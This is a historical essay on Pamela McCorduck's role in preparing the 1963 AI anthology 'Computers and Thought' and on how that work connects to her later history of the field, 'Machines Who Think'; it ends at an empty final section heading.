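# Pamela McCorduck's Work on "Computers and Thought" (1963)

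## The anthology and why it was made

*Computers and Thought* (1963), edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, was the first anthology of research on artificial intelligence (AI) and collected about twenty papers. Feigenbaum and Feldman were young assistant professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021), an English student who had worked her way through college as a typist in Berkeley's business school, helped them prepare the manuscript by fetching the papers from the campus libraries, pasting them up and typing. In 1979 she published *Machines Who Think*, an early history of AI that draws on interviews with the field's founders. Several of those founders had papers in the anthology, which raises the question of how far her work on it led to the history.

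Feigenbaum had trained as an electrical engineer and later became known for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. Feldman came from psychology. Four older researchers were also important. Herbert Simon, a social scientist, had supervised both editors at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. He wrote textbooks in half a dozen subjects and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Allen Newell, Simon's former student, built programs with him that imitate human thinking. John McCarthy gave artificial intelligence its name and designed the programming language LISP. Marvin Minsky was a mathematician whose doctoral thesis was on networks of artificial neurons. He and McCarthy organised a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which historians usually treat as the start of the field.

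### A course without a textbook

AI reached Berkeley through the business school because Simon worked in one, Carnegie's Graduate School of Industrial Administration. Anyone who wanted to study thinking machines with him and Newell had to enrol there. Feigenbaum described how he came to enrol in an interview for the Computer History Museum, *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). In January 1956 he was an undergraduate in a class of six when Simon walked in and announced that over Christmas he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. Simon meant the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in elementary logic. The students asked what he meant by a machine, and he handed them the manual for an IBM 701 computer. Feigenbaum read it through the night and decided by morning that he had to learn more about computers.

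Three and a half years later, Feigenbaum had a doctorate and needed a job. Simon first tried to place him at Stanford, which had strong psychologists, but without success. A job at a business school was easier to get because Feigenbaum had what he called a "union card" in business, signed by Simon. Feldman arrived at Berkeley in the autumn of 1959, and Feigenbaum followed a year later, after a fellowship in England.

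They taught organisation theory, as their employer expected, and also AI. Their branch of AI was called simulation of cognitive processes, which meant writing programs that reproduce how people think rather than programs that only need to perform well. Most of the students were from business, and a few came from psychology, engineering or operations research. The course was unusual enough for Feigenbaum to describe it in "An Experimental Course in Simulation of Cognitive Processes", published in the journal *Behavioral Science* in April 1962, according to a list of his publications at Stanford University.

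Feigenbaum recalled that there were excellent papers for the course but no books, so the two teachers sent students to the library and handed out photocopies. Alan Turing's essay on whether machines can think had appeared in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. Other papers were in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, the proceedings of computer conferences and of a symposium on bionics, and a German volume called *Lernende Automaten* ("learning automata"). They were scattered partly by accident, since a scientist might owe a paper to a conference, and partly because many disciplines had taken up the idea of thinking machines at once and none had a journal for it. A student at Berkeley could find the papers in several small science and engineering libraries, but a student elsewhere might never have heard of half of them.

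The editors concluded that other universities must have the same difficulty. Feigenbaum told the museum that it "wasn't just our students who were interested in this". They took the papers they were already using, asked colleagues to write a few more, and added short passages to put each one in context.

### Results and a declared bias

Feigenbaum and Feldman's main rule for selecting papers was that they should report results. Speculation about what computers might one day do was easy to find in 1960, and the editors wanted accounts of how programs had performed when run. Turing's essay is an obvious exception because it isn't based on a program. It proposes the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. The essay appealed to Feigenbaum because it treated intelligence as something to judge by behaviour,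 which suits an experimental subject. But he said that reading Turing had affected him much less than seeing what Simon and Newell had built.

In their introduction, the editors also took sides in a dispute over method. They preferred cognitive models, which are programs that start with complex, hand-built ways of processing information. The alternative was neural cybernetics, in which networks of many simple elements, loosely modelled on nerve cells, learn from scratch. They argued that getting a machine to do anything intelligent was hard enough without requiring it to begin from nothing, so a programmer should build in as much as people already understood about the task. They also said that cognitive models had produced results, while those of neural cybernetics were "barely discernible".

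This was a judgment on a serious rival approach, neural networks. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had made "neuron nets" one of the main headings in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, credited a long list of researchers with work on them, and reported partial results that needed more theory. Frank Rosenblatt, who had since built the perceptron, the best-known neural network of the day, has no paper in the anthology.

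The preference rested on a view about the right level at which to explain thinking. According to Feigenbaum, nobody at Carnegie talked about the brain; Simon's group modelled the mind as a system that stores, compares and rearranges symbols. He defended this by comparing it to physics, where the pressure of a gas can be explained by a law relating pressure, volume and temperature, or by the motion of individual molecules against the container wall. Both explanations are correct, and the first is more useful for many purposes. The comparison shows that a science of symbols could proceed without a science of neurons, but it gives no reason to think that networks of simple elements would fail as a way of building intelligent machines. The editors' only evidence for that claim was the thin record of results up to 1963.

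Their judgment was a fair description of that record but failed as a guide to the future. Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems, and *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2026 award winners* (Smith, 2026) reports that Jiajun Wu of Stanford won the 2026 prize named after the anthology for "uniting neural and symbolic representations".

The last paragraphs of the introduction have aged better. In them, Feigenbaum argued that the field should move towards induction, by which he meant taking in data, building a model of the world from it, and revising that model as more data arrives. He later admitted that he had no plan for how to do this. His account of induction is a reasonable description of what neural networks do today, though he expected to achieve it with symbols.

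### What the programs did

The book's two main parts reflect a split in the field. Researchers in the first part wanted machines that performed well by whatever means worked. Those in the second wanted programs that followed the same steps as a person. People on the engineering side liked to point out that nobody builds aeroplanes with flapping, feathered wings. After the two parts come a survey of the field by Minsky, an essay by Paul Armer on attitudes to intelligent machines, and Minsky's bibliography, which he thought might have been the first with an index of keywords.

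Simon (1995), in *Artificial intelligence*, called the book a classic and saw three aims in it. He read the programs that played games and proved theorems as attempts at a general theory of intelligent systems, and all of the second part as work toward a theory of the human mind. He thought the rest of the first part was about getting useful work done, and his example was Fred Tonge's program for dividing up the jobs on an assembly line. This loose group also includes James Slagle's program for freshman calculus integration problems, programs that recognised simple patterns, and programs that answered questions within tight limits on topic and grammar.

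Arthur Samuel's checkers player gives a good idea of the first part. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks Bio*, credits this paper, which first appeared in 1959, with introducing the term "machine learning". No computer of the time could follow every line of play in checkers to the end of the game, so Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum,

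score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures some feature of the board, such as the balance of pieces or freedom of movement, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move that came out on top.

Samuel's program learned in two ways. It could store positions along with the scores it had worked out for them. When a stored position turned up at the edge of a later search, the program used the saved score, which in effect let it search further ahead. It could also correct the weights in its scoring formula. It compared the formula's score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from that position. Looking ahead is more reliable, so the program treated any gap as an error in the formula and shifted the weights to reduce it. Samuel set two copies to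 play each other and let only one of them adjust its weights. He reported that after eight or ten hours of play, the program could beat him.

One can see why the paper appealed to the editors. Samuel had a working program and a measurable result. He had also supplied the rules, the search method and the list of features himself, so the program started with a good deal of knowledge and had to learn only how much each feature mattered. He did not claim that people play checkers this way.

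Feigenbaum's own contribution, in the second part, had to meet a different standard because his program, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), imitated people. It learned lists of nonsense syllables such as DAX and JIR, a task psychologists had used in experiments since the nineteenth century. EPAM's memory began empty and grew into a branching tree, with syllables stored at the ends of the branches. Each fork tested a feature of a letter, such as a loop or a straight line, and the program added a fork only when it needed one to tell two syllables apart. This offered an explanation for why people find it easier to recognise something than to recall it. EPAM could recognise a syllable using just enough tests to separate it from the others on the list, but it could recall one only if it had stored every letter.

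EPAM succeeded if its behaviour matched the data from human experiments, so a version that memorised everything at once would have failed. Feigenbaum soon found that he cared less about this kind of match than Simon and Newell did. He wanted "really smart machines", and after one more version of EPAM he largely left psychology to them.

### Simon's advice and the book's reception

The editors first took the manuscript to Prentice-Hall, where Simon was an adviser. It seemed a safe choice, since both editors were his former students and he had written some of the papers. Simon told the firm to turn the book down because it would not sell enough copies. McGraw-Hill, which had an office across the bay from Berkeley in Marin County, gladly accepted it and published it at 552 pages. According to Feigenbaum, it sold well, and Simon later told him that advising against it had been one of the big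 mistakes of his career.

Two notices from 1964 survive among Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford. *Review of Feigenbaum and Feldman, Computers and Thought anthology* (Rapaport, 1964) is by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, whose name is spelled "Rapaport" in the archive. It appeared in *Management Science*, whose readers were much like the editors' colleagues. Its catalogue entry reads "great review", but that praise comes from the editor's side and is little evidence of how anyone else received the book. Edmund Berkeley, who had written *Giant Brains*, an early popular book on computers, borrowed the anthology's title for *Computers and Thought* (1964), an editorial in the February issue of *Computers and Automation*.

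The book's later use is better evidence of its standing. With almost nothing else in print, it became the standard textbook by default, and translations followed into Russian, Japanese, Polish and Spanish, according to History of Information's *Feigenbaum & Feldman Issue "Computers and Thought," the First Anthology*. It also reached amateurs. Creative Computing (1977), a collection from a magazine for hobbyists, includes an article that reworks the editors' introduction and Armer's essay. AAAI Press and the MIT Press reprinted the whole book in 1995. Some admirers have said that it already contained all of AI in principle, with only technical commentary to come. McCorduck, who had handled every paper in it, disagreed because it contained nothing about robots and its ideas developed in ways nobody had foreseen.

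The anthology was a success, but it had some twenty papers, and royalties split among all the contributors would have come to very little each. The editors, Feigenbaum and Feldman, wrote to everyone and proposed using the money for a prize instead. They wanted it to go to a young researcher, for an outstanding thesis or the first few years of work, because most scientific prizes came at the end of a career. They entrusted it to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which now pays for it itself. Terry Winograd received the first Computers and Thought Award in 1971. Pin-Yu Chen won it in 2023, Nisarg Shah in 2024 and Aditya Grover in 2025.

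## What McCorduck did on the manuscript

McCorduck gave the fullest account of her work on the anthology in her 2019 memoir, *This Could Be Important*. Feigenbaum gave a shorter one in 2007. The only known record from the time is a line of thanks in the anthology.

### The offer

From the summer of 1959, McCorduck spent her weekday afternoons typing in the basement of South Hall, the Victorian building that housed Berkeley's business school. She came over from her English classes and typed course outlines, reading lists, exams and economics papers, and one summer she typed an entire accounting textbook. Feldman, who arrived that autumn, gave her transcripts of his psychology experiments to type. The experiments used nonsense syllables of the kind EPAM learned, and she named her two goldfish Jik and Dax after them. She had also typed "artificial intelligence" in course outlines without finding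 out what it meant.

She ran errands to the computer centre, which was in another basement a few buildings away. The faculty anxiously warned her not to drop the punched cards or mix them up. She handed in a stack and came back a day later for the printout from a single run. Feigenbaum remembered a similar arrangement when the computer scientist Donald Knuth interviewed him for the Computer History Museum. Berkeley did not let him touch the machine either, and he had been spoiled at Carnegie, where he could book the computer and run it himself.

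In the autumn of 1960, McCorduck was in her last term before graduating in January 1961. She planned to start law school in September and needed a job for the months between. Feigenbaum asked whether she wanted to spend her free semester working on the book. She accepted enthusiastically and only then asked what it was about. He told her that artificial intelligence was computers behaving in such a way that, if humans did the same, "we'd say, 'Ah! That's intelligent behavior.'"

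This is an operational definition, which identifies intelligence by what a machine does and leaves open how the machine does it. McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues had already described the problem in nearly the same terms in their 1955 Dartmouth proposal. The definition was broader than Feigenbaum's own research on imitating people, since it also covered programs like Samuel's checkers player.

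McCorduck later pointed out that such a definition depends on its time and place. Nineteenth-century employers paid clerks and bookkeepers for work that took intelligence, and machines have since replaced them without much fuss. According to her, as programs grew more complex, Feigenbaum came to think that a computer doing a task that required intelligence should also be able to explain its reasoning to people's satisfaction.

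In 1960 McCorduck found the idea of intelligent computers ludicrous, but she took the job anyway. The computers she had seen were flashing lights and tape drives that stopped at the smallest error in their instructions, and intelligence was what her teachers in English, classics and architecture cared about.

She told the story a little differently in a podcast interview about the memoir. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 20*, which neither she nor the host had corrected, both professors make the offer, and she is waiting to go to graduate school. Who made the offer matters little, because she worked for both men. The mention of graduate school may not conflict with the memoir, since Americans study law after a first degree. Both versions place the conversation in 1960. Feigenbaum reached Berkeley in September of that year, so he must have made the offer in the few months before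 she graduated.

### Fetching, cutting and pasting

McCorduck had studied in the main library, but collecting the papers took her to smaller libraries around the northern part of the campus. She wrote little about the cutting, pasting and typing that followed. This work was presumably meant to turn papers from journals and conference volumes, which came in different formats, into the single manuscript the publisher needed.

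Copying was a chore. When Feigenbaum talked to Knuth about the course readings, he could not remember how the library had copied them, and he became nervous about having said "copy machine." Knuth recalled that Xerox machines were rare, and that at Caltech in about 1962 he had to walk several buildings away to use one. Presumably McCorduck retyped whatever she could not copy cleanly.

Neither editor minded when she worked as long as she got the work done. She mostly worked in the evenings, when her new husband, Tom Tellefsen, was busy with his architecture studies. People who worked with computers also kept late hours, so there were graduate students around. They were good company, and she picked up from them what she needed to know about scientific method.

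Feigenbaum and Feldman also took McCorduck to see their editor at McGraw-Hill's office in Marin County. She had been reading since she was four and had a vague idea that she might one day be involved in writing books, and she described the chance to visit a publisher as "catnip". Feigenbaum and Feldman evidently thought of her as part of the project, since a typist had no obvious reason to be at such a meeting, but she never suggested that she had a say in what they agreed with the publisher.

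### Whether she was an editor

After McCorduck died in October 2021, at least one notice overstated her role in the anthology. *Pamela McCorDuck Dies* (2021), a blog post, reproduces a short summary of her New York Times obituary, and the summary says she "co-edited" the book with Feigenbaum and Feldman. Richard Sandomir, who wrote the obituary, *Pamela McCorduck, Historian of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 80*, had instead written that she "helped edit" it. That wording is in the opening paragraphs, which Slashdot posted under the same title. Further down, Sandomir reported that she had called herself a "gofer" and that Feigenbaum considered her essential.

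Feigenbaum and Feldman did not count McCorduck as a co-editor. Feigenbaum's list of publications at Stanford University describes the anthology as "co-edited with Julian Feldman" and mentions nobody else. The same list names two co-editors for volumes of his later *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, so he did not habitually leave co-editors out. McCorduck did not claim the title either. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said that she had "worked on a book edited by" the two men.

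The book grew out of Feigenbaum's and Feldman's course readings, which left little room for a third person to choose its contents. Feigenbaum told Knuth that he had volunteered to write the introduction because he was more inclined to write than Feldman and could cover AI as opposed to human cognition. He guessed that Feldman had written the notes linking the papers and had made sure the book was "packaged right". McCorduck remembered both men adding these notes. Neither she nor Feigenbaum said she wrote any of the notes or picked any of the papers.

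Feigenbaum then told Knuth that "the person who really did the work" was McCorduck, whom he described as his and Feldman's secretary. He was being generous, and had reason to be, because by 2007 he and McCorduck had been friends for more than forty years and had written a book together. He also admitted to only a "misty recollection" of who had done what. But his compliment is about labour, and it fits the fetching and typing that she described. So does his remark for the obituary that she had "helped us assemble" the papers, since she collected them from half a dozen libraries and pasted them up.

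"Helped edit" is a fair description of McCorduck's work if editing includes preparing a manuscript for the printer, but "co-edited" is wrong because the editors of a collection choose what goes into it and are responsible for that choice.

Carnegie Mellon University's obituary, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021), errs in the other direction. It dates her first encounters with computer scientists to Stanford in the 1960s and omits both Berkeley and the anthology. Anyone relying on it would conclude that she met Feigenbaum several years later than she did.

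### The thanks in the preface

The editors thanked "Mrs. Pamela Tellefsen" in the 1963 preface for "toil, patience, and care over many months". Tellefsen was her name from her first marriage, to Thomas Tellefsen, which ended in divorce before she married the computer scientist Joseph Traub in 1969. She wrote her own books as Pamela McCorduck, so a search of the anthology for that name will not find the passage.

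The editors thanked McCorduck for her toil and patience, which suits an assistant who had done months of fiddly cutting and pasting well. They did not mention advice or judgment. They thanked Rita R. Feldman separately for the index, so McCorduck did not do that part of the work.

### How long the job lasted

Feigenbaum had offered her one semester of work, but the gap between her graduation and the start of law school was about eight months, from January to September 1961. The "many months" mentioned in the preface could fit within that gap. However, the book includes material from later in 1961 and from 1962, so the editors were still adding to the manuscript after she had planned to leave.

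She never went to law school, so she may have stayed on. Feigenbaum told Knuth that she "worked for us straight through", which supports this. The trip to Marin County also supports it, because by then the editors had assembled a manuscript and Prentice-Hall had rejected it, which would have been a lot to happen in one semester. But she may also have finished her share in 1961 and gone along to the publisher later, or somebody else may have typed the last few papers.

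Feigenbaum's chronology may be unreliable. He said that he and Feldman had hired McCorduck as a junior (a third-year student), but he was in England for most of her third year and arrived when she was about to graduate. He may have been thinking of the typing she did for Feldman before he arrived. If he misremembered when her job began, he could also have misremembered when it ended. The New York Times dated her degree to 1960 and she dated her graduation to January 1961, but the discrepancy is small because her last term began in the autumn of 1960.

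McCorduck left Berkeley between 1961 and 1963, probably after more than the one semester she had signed up for, but she gave no date. She wrote that by the time the book came out in 1963, she had left the campus and was working in her family's business, which did not suit her. Her father owned beauty colleges. She stayed in the business until Feigenbaum offered her a job at Stanford in 1965.

The preface is the best evidence that McCorduck did the work and that it took months, because the editors wrote it when the job was fresh in their minds. It gives no details, so for those we have to rely on Feigenbaum, speaking 44 years after the book was published, and McCorduck, writing 12 years after that. Their accounts agree on the main points but are not independent. Old friends who retell the same stories for decades tend to end up with the same version, and McCorduck told Fridman that she and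 Feigenbaum saw each other every month or so.

McCorduck checked some of her memories against journals while writing the memoir. She told Rutt she was surprised to find in them how often she used to meet Simon. But those entries were from Pittsburgh in the 1970s, and she mentioned nothing similar for Berkeley. Her account of the conversation with Feigenbaum about the meaning of artificial intelligence is best read as a reconstruction. She words the definition differently in the memoir and in the Rutt interview, though the idea is the same.

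An account in one of her earlier books would be stronger evidence than the memoir. It would most likely be in *Machines Who Think* (1979) or *The Universal Machine* (1985), a book about the spread of computers. But even *Machines Who Think* appeared sixteen years after the anthology, and by then she had also worked for Feigenbaum at Stanford and interviewed many of the people whose papers she had pasted up.

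## How she came to know Simon, Newell, McCarthy and Minsky

McCorduck prepared papers by three of the four founders for the anthology, but there is no sign that she met any of them while doing it. She met McCarthy at Stanford in the mid-1960s. She met Simon and Newell in Pittsburgh in 1971, after marrying a computer scientist who took a job at their university. She met Minsky last, when she was already collecting interviews for *Machines Who Think*.

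### The founders in the anthology

Newell and Simon wrote three of the papers. They wrote two of these, on the Logic Theorist and on chess programs, with Cliff Shaw, a gifted programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica. The third was about the General Problem Solver, a later program they hoped would solve problems of any kind. The program compared the present situation with the goal and searched for a step that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet take that step, it set a subgoal of removing the obstacle.

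Minsky contributed the survey and the bibliography near the end of the book. McCarthy contributed nothing and is mentioned only in passing, as when other authors thank him for his help. The editors' preference for results may explain his absence. He wanted to give machines knowledge in the form of mathematical logic, and his main proposal of the late 1950s, the Advice Taker, was for a program he had not built. But the editors had made an exception for Turing, so they could have made one for McCarthy too.

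McCorduck knew Simon's name before anyone mentioned the anthology to her. In *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalled that it appeared throughout the reading lists she typed for the business school, for courses from municipal administration to the theory of the firm. She concluded that business must be a very thin subject if one man had a hand in almost every textbook. The names of McCarthy and Minsky meant nothing to her then. Minsky's must have become familiar once she had to prepare his survey and a long bibliography, but she admitted that she barely understood the book's substance while working on it. She did notice that many contributors had been at Carnegie.

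Simon was the founder she was most likely to have met in those months. He spent a year's leave at RAND, in California, around 1960–61, at about the time she started on the manuscript. Feigenbaum, one of her employers, saw him during that year. But McCorduck dated her first meeting with Simon to 1971. McCarthy and Minsky were across the country at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962. She may have dealt with letters from some of the contributors, though she never mentioned any.

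### Feigenbaum's call and McCarthy

Feigenbaum was the lasting acquaintance she made through the anthology. She wrote that the book and their friendship began together. She described Feldman walking in on the two of them chatting during that time, calling them *yentas* (gossips) and telling her the friendship was *bashert* (fated), a word she had to look up in a Yiddish dictionary. Feigenbaum arrived at Berkeley in her last term, so without the book he would have known her for only a few months, as a typist in the basement.

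In 1965 he moved to Stanford, which had one of the first computer science departments, and phoned to ask her to be his assistant. He was also running the computation centre, which served the whole campus. One of her first projects was to interview professors in every department that used the computers and write up what they used them for. She also took minutes while manufacturers competed to sell the centre a new machine.

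Much of her job at Stanford was talking to researchers, whereas at Berkeley she had spent her time with other people's papers. Anyone who wanted to see Feigenbaum had to come through her office in Polya Hall, which had a connecting door to his, and visitors talked to her while they waited. The computer scientist John Reynolds taught her about Venn diagrams, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, gave her a quick course in mass spectroscopy.

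She was also at Stanford when AI first moved her. In 1965 she had to show a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, around the department. He wanted to try Doctor, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that held typed conversations in the manner of a therapist. Yershov knew he was typing to a machine, but when it asked about his family, he began to confide his worries about his wife and children. McCorduck and several graduate students stood behind him, embarrassed. She had been around AI for five years by then, and she wrote that "something changed for me" at that moment. She contrasted the exchange with chess, checkers, theorems and puzzles, which are roughly what the programs in the first part of the anthology worked on.

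McCarthy still had his office in Polya Hall when she first met him, so they met in 1965 or 1966. He was moving his research group to a building in the hills about five miles away, which became the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Feigenbaum had come to Stanford partly because he hoped to work with McCarthy. The two remained friendly but took their research in different directions.

She and McCarthy got on but did not become close. She visited his laboratory and went to at least one party at his house. Around 1966 he came into her office with a pledge against the Vietnam War, which was to be published in the student newspaper. Those who signed it promised to shelter deserters. She thought the war was wrong but worried about the risk to herself. McCarthy stood and waited, and she signed. Shortly before she left for New York, he took her for coffee after a party at Feigenbaum's.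 Neither of them was much good at small talk. She told him that people considered him odd, and after a silence he said, "No. I'm just shy."

These stories are about a colleague who worked down the corridor. When McCorduck wanted McCarthy's help with the history in July 1973, Feigenbaum had to arrange a lunch to reacquaint them.

McCorduck was inconsistent about when she left Stanford. In one chapter she placed her last days in Polya Hall in 1966, in another she said she left in 1967, and elsewhere she wrote that she had worked there for two years. The New York Times reported that she worked as Feigenbaum's executive assistant "for several years", which is too long by any of her own dates. She left because her marriage was breaking up and she wanted to be more than somebody's assistant. She had applied unsuccessfully to be the computation centre's technical writer.

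### Simon and Newell in Pittsburgh

She had also met Joseph Traub at Stanford. He worked at Bell Labs, and she got to know him properly in New York, where she was studying writing at Columbia University. They married in December 1969 and moved to Seattle the following year. In 1971 Carnegie Mellon University, formerly the Carnegie Institute of Technology, offered him the chair of its computer science department, which needed rebuilding because several of its leading researchers had just left.

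McCorduck moved to Pittsburgh because of Traub's job. She had no plan to write about AI, and the book she began there was a novel about television news. If Traub had stayed in Seattle, which they both loved, she probably would not have come to know Simon and Newell well.

McCorduck met Simon and Newell at a party to welcome her and her husband. She recalled that she "stood mute before Herb Simon" and could hardly bring herself to shake his hand. Newell frightened her a little less. Raj Reddy, who worked on getting computers to understand speech, was also there, and she noted that she had met him before, because he had been a graduate student at Stanford. She did not say this about Simon or Newell. She gave 1971 as the year "we first met" for Simon, and the contrast with Reddy is the best evidence that she had not met Newell before either.

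Her shyness that evening was partly due to the anthology. She listed three things that had taught her how eminent the Carnegie people were: the reading lists she typed, from which she had learned Simon's name; the anthology, with its many Carnegie contributors; and her time at Stanford, which "filled out the map".

McCorduck taught at the University of Pittsburgh, though some accounts published after her death place her at Carnegie Mellon. The New York Times reported that she taught in Carnegie Mellon's English department. *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (2021), a tribute on a computer science blog, also has her teaching English there, although its author knew her through Traub. She described being hired by Robert Whitman, the head of the University of Pittsburgh's English department, on the strength of two published novels, and he joked to her about the 42-storey Gothic tower they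 worked in. Aupperlee, writing for Carnegie Mellon, also placed her at the University of Pittsburgh, and Carnegie Mellon is unlikely to have mistakenly placed one of its own teachers at another university. When she and Traub were both looking for posts in 1970, she was also told repeatedly that universities did not hire married couples, which makes it less likely that Carnegie Mellon employed them both.

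The mistake matters here because it implies that Simon and Newell were her colleagues. She knew them because her husband headed their department, and she also knew Simon because he walked past her house. Her own department bored her with its squabbles over the photocopying budget, so she went to Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists for better company.

In her first winter in Pittsburgh, McCorduck knew nobody and spent her time driving around the city and the countryside. By 1974 she and Simon were friends. He walked home past her house on Northumberland Street, and if she saw his beret go by above the hedge, she would lean out and offer him a sherry. He came in almost every week. They talked about languages, painting and music as well as AI, and he gossiped about his colleagues. In 1976 the two of them planned a monthly discussion group with a topic set in advance. It had eight members,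 including Newell, Traub and the novelist Mark Harris, and she named it the Squirrel Hill Sages after the neighbourhood where they all lived.

Newell was harder to win over. He thought people who moved to California were "only interested in getting a suntan", and McCorduck disliked Pittsburgh and badly wanted to return to California. In 1973 the University of California, San Diego, tried to recruit Traub. Newell was Traub's mentor and needed him to stay. He relaxed after Traub turned San Diego down and the couple bought a house in Pittsburgh. McCorduck believed Newell warmed to her because she had turned out to be a serious interviewer who meant to write a good history. By the summer of 1977 they were good enough friends to have a long dinner alone at a conference in Boston and talk throughout a six-hour flight to San Francisco.

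So McCorduck's work on the history contributed to her friendship with Newell at least as much as the friendship contributed to the work. It is less clear whether this was also true of Simon. She had known him for two years when she had the idea for the book in July 1973, but the earliest journal entry she quoted in her chapter about him is from February 1974, when she was already working on the book.

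Feigenbaum gave a simpler sequence of events when he spoke to The New York Times after her death. He said Carnegie Mellon was a "saturated milieu of the great and greatest in A.I.", and that she decided to write the field's history once she was there. He added that some of these people had written papers she prepared for the anthology. Of the four founders, only Simon and Newell were both at Carnegie Mellon and in the anthology. McCarthy was at Stanford and had no paper in the book, and Minsky was at MIT.

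His account also omits that he gave her the job at Stanford, where she met both McCarthy and Traub. He probably would not have thought of her for it if they had not worked on the anthology together. The book is therefore connected to her knowing the founders, but only loosely. It explains the telephone call in 1965, but not her marriage to Traub four years later or Carnegie Mellon's need for a new head of department in 1971.

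### Minsky

After the lunch with McCarthy in July 1973, McCorduck wrote in her journal that, according to Traub, Newell and Simon were often annoyed with McCarthy and Minsky for refusing to behave responsibly as elder statesmen of the field. She took McCarthy's side because she had just spent nearly four hours enjoying his company. She also wrote, "I don't know enough about Minsky".

McCorduck may have met Minsky briefly at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon, which both had a steady stream of visitors, without forming an opinion of him. But she described no such meeting, and she readily told stories about brushes with well-known people, including one about the novelist Ken Kesey, who lived down the road from her in the 1960s and whom she failed to meet for twenty years. She also needed somebody to put her in touch with the researchers at MIT, though by the time she wrote the memoir she couldn't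 remember who had done it. It may well have been Feigenbaum or McCarthy, who had both already agreed to help her.

She began interviewing people in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1975, and Minsky was among the first. She gave no earlier date for any contact with him, although she had started work on the book that contained his survey some fourteen years before. He was welcoming and gave her a great deal of his time. In February 1977 she spent most of a day at his house in Brookline, where he played her fugues he had composed and wondered aloud whether to give up his career for music. The house was so cold that she had to leave sooner than she wanted. A few days later he and his wife, Gloria Rudisch, had her and Traub to dinner.

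## From the anthology to a history of the field

### A novel that became a history

*Machines Who Think* began with a story Feigenbaum told McCorduck in the summer of 1973, when she and Traub were staying at Stanford so that he could do research away from his department. McCarthy, who now had a pilot's licence, had made an emergency landing at a remote spot in Alaska, where rescuers found him only by chance. McCorduck had finished her novel about television news and was looking for a new project, and the story made her think of writing a novel about the unusual people she knew in AI.

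Then one afternoon she wondered why it had to be a novel. She thought a history would be easy, since she could interview a few key people and splice the interviews together. On 4 July she described the idea to Traub as an intellectual history of AI, told by the people making it while they were still alive. He loved it. Five days later she described it to Feigenbaum, who was encouraging. When she began to doubt that she could handle the science, he said she had plenty of friends who would help. He also suggested concentrating on the personalities and "the genealogy of ideas" rather than detailed analysis, which suited her as a novelist.

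Feigenbaum promised to win McCarthy over and arranged the lunch at the Stanford Faculty Club. McCarthy thought it was too soon for a history because the major ideas had not yet emerged, and he suggested that McCorduck write about a mathematical project instead. She replied that she was "not a woman in search of a project". By the end of the afternoon he had muttered, more or less, that it was her time to waste, and agreed to cooperate. She told the same story on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where she justified starting so early by saying that the founders were "alive and kicking" and could talk about what they were doing.

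McCarthy had a point, because much of what AI now depends on came later. But a historian who waited twenty years for the ideas to settle could not have interviewed Samuel, Shaw or Newell, who had all died by then.

Newell, Simon and Reddy also agreed to take part. McCorduck suspected they mainly wanted to keep her busy so that she would not draw Traub away from Pittsburgh.

McCorduck does not mention the anthology in her account of that summer. She never wrote that it gave her the idea for the history, so any causal link between the two books is an inference. The best argument for a link is that she had come to know Feigenbaum through the anthology, and he supplied the anecdote that started her thinking, talked her out of her doubts and brought McCarthy to lunch.

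### The interviews and who paid for them

McCorduck interviewed Feigenbaum first. SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in a shared catalogue of archives, lists thirty-six people she interviewed in 1974 and 1975. Besides the four founders, they include Claude Shannon, who founded information theory; Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic; and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war.

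Twelve of the thirty-six had papers in the anthology: Newell, Simon, Shaw, Minsky, Armer, Samuel, Slagle, Tonge, Herbert Gelernter, Oliver Selfridge and the two editors. Most would have been obvious choices for a list of early AI researchers. Tonge, who wrote the assembly-line program, is less obvious, and McCorduck may have thought of him because she had handled his paper.

In her memoir, McCorduck said she began interviewing around Cambridge in March 1975. But Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics who later used her transcripts, dated her interview with Minsky to 12 October 1974. If he copied the date correctly, she met Minsky at least five months earlier than the memoir suggests.

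The sources disagree more sharply about the money. According to SNAC, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, paid for the project with a grant. McCorduck wrote that the Endowment "couldn't say no fast enough", even though it had a programme for work that joined the sciences and the humanities, and she was an English teacher writing about a science with roots in myth. She needed funds to travel and to have the tapes transcribed. The Office of Naval Research found the project interesting and said it would think about it. The National Science Foundation was also interested but objected that she was not a trained historian of science.

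Money then arrived from an anonymous donor at MIT. She suspected that Newell or Reddy was behind it, but both denied it. After the book came out, she learned that the donor was Edward Fredkin, whose private foundation supported oddball projects. She wrote that the book would not have existed without him.

Her version is more convincing. She remembered the refusal as the first sign of the humanities' coldness towards AI, which troubled her for years, and she had no obvious reason to invent it. The catalogue gives no date or amount for the grant. Perhaps whoever described the collection found her application among the papers and assumed it had succeeded. The Endowment could also have funded something later, but she mentioned no later grant.

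Fredkin, who financed the book, was one of the thirty-six people she interviewed for it. She did not know that the money was his, so she could not have favoured him out of gratitude. But it came from inside the field, after three public bodies had failed to provide any. No professional historians were competing with her. Many years later she asked a historian of science why she had met none in the 1970s, and the historian replied, a little embarrassed, that they "weren't sure it would turn out to be important".

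### What she took from the anthology

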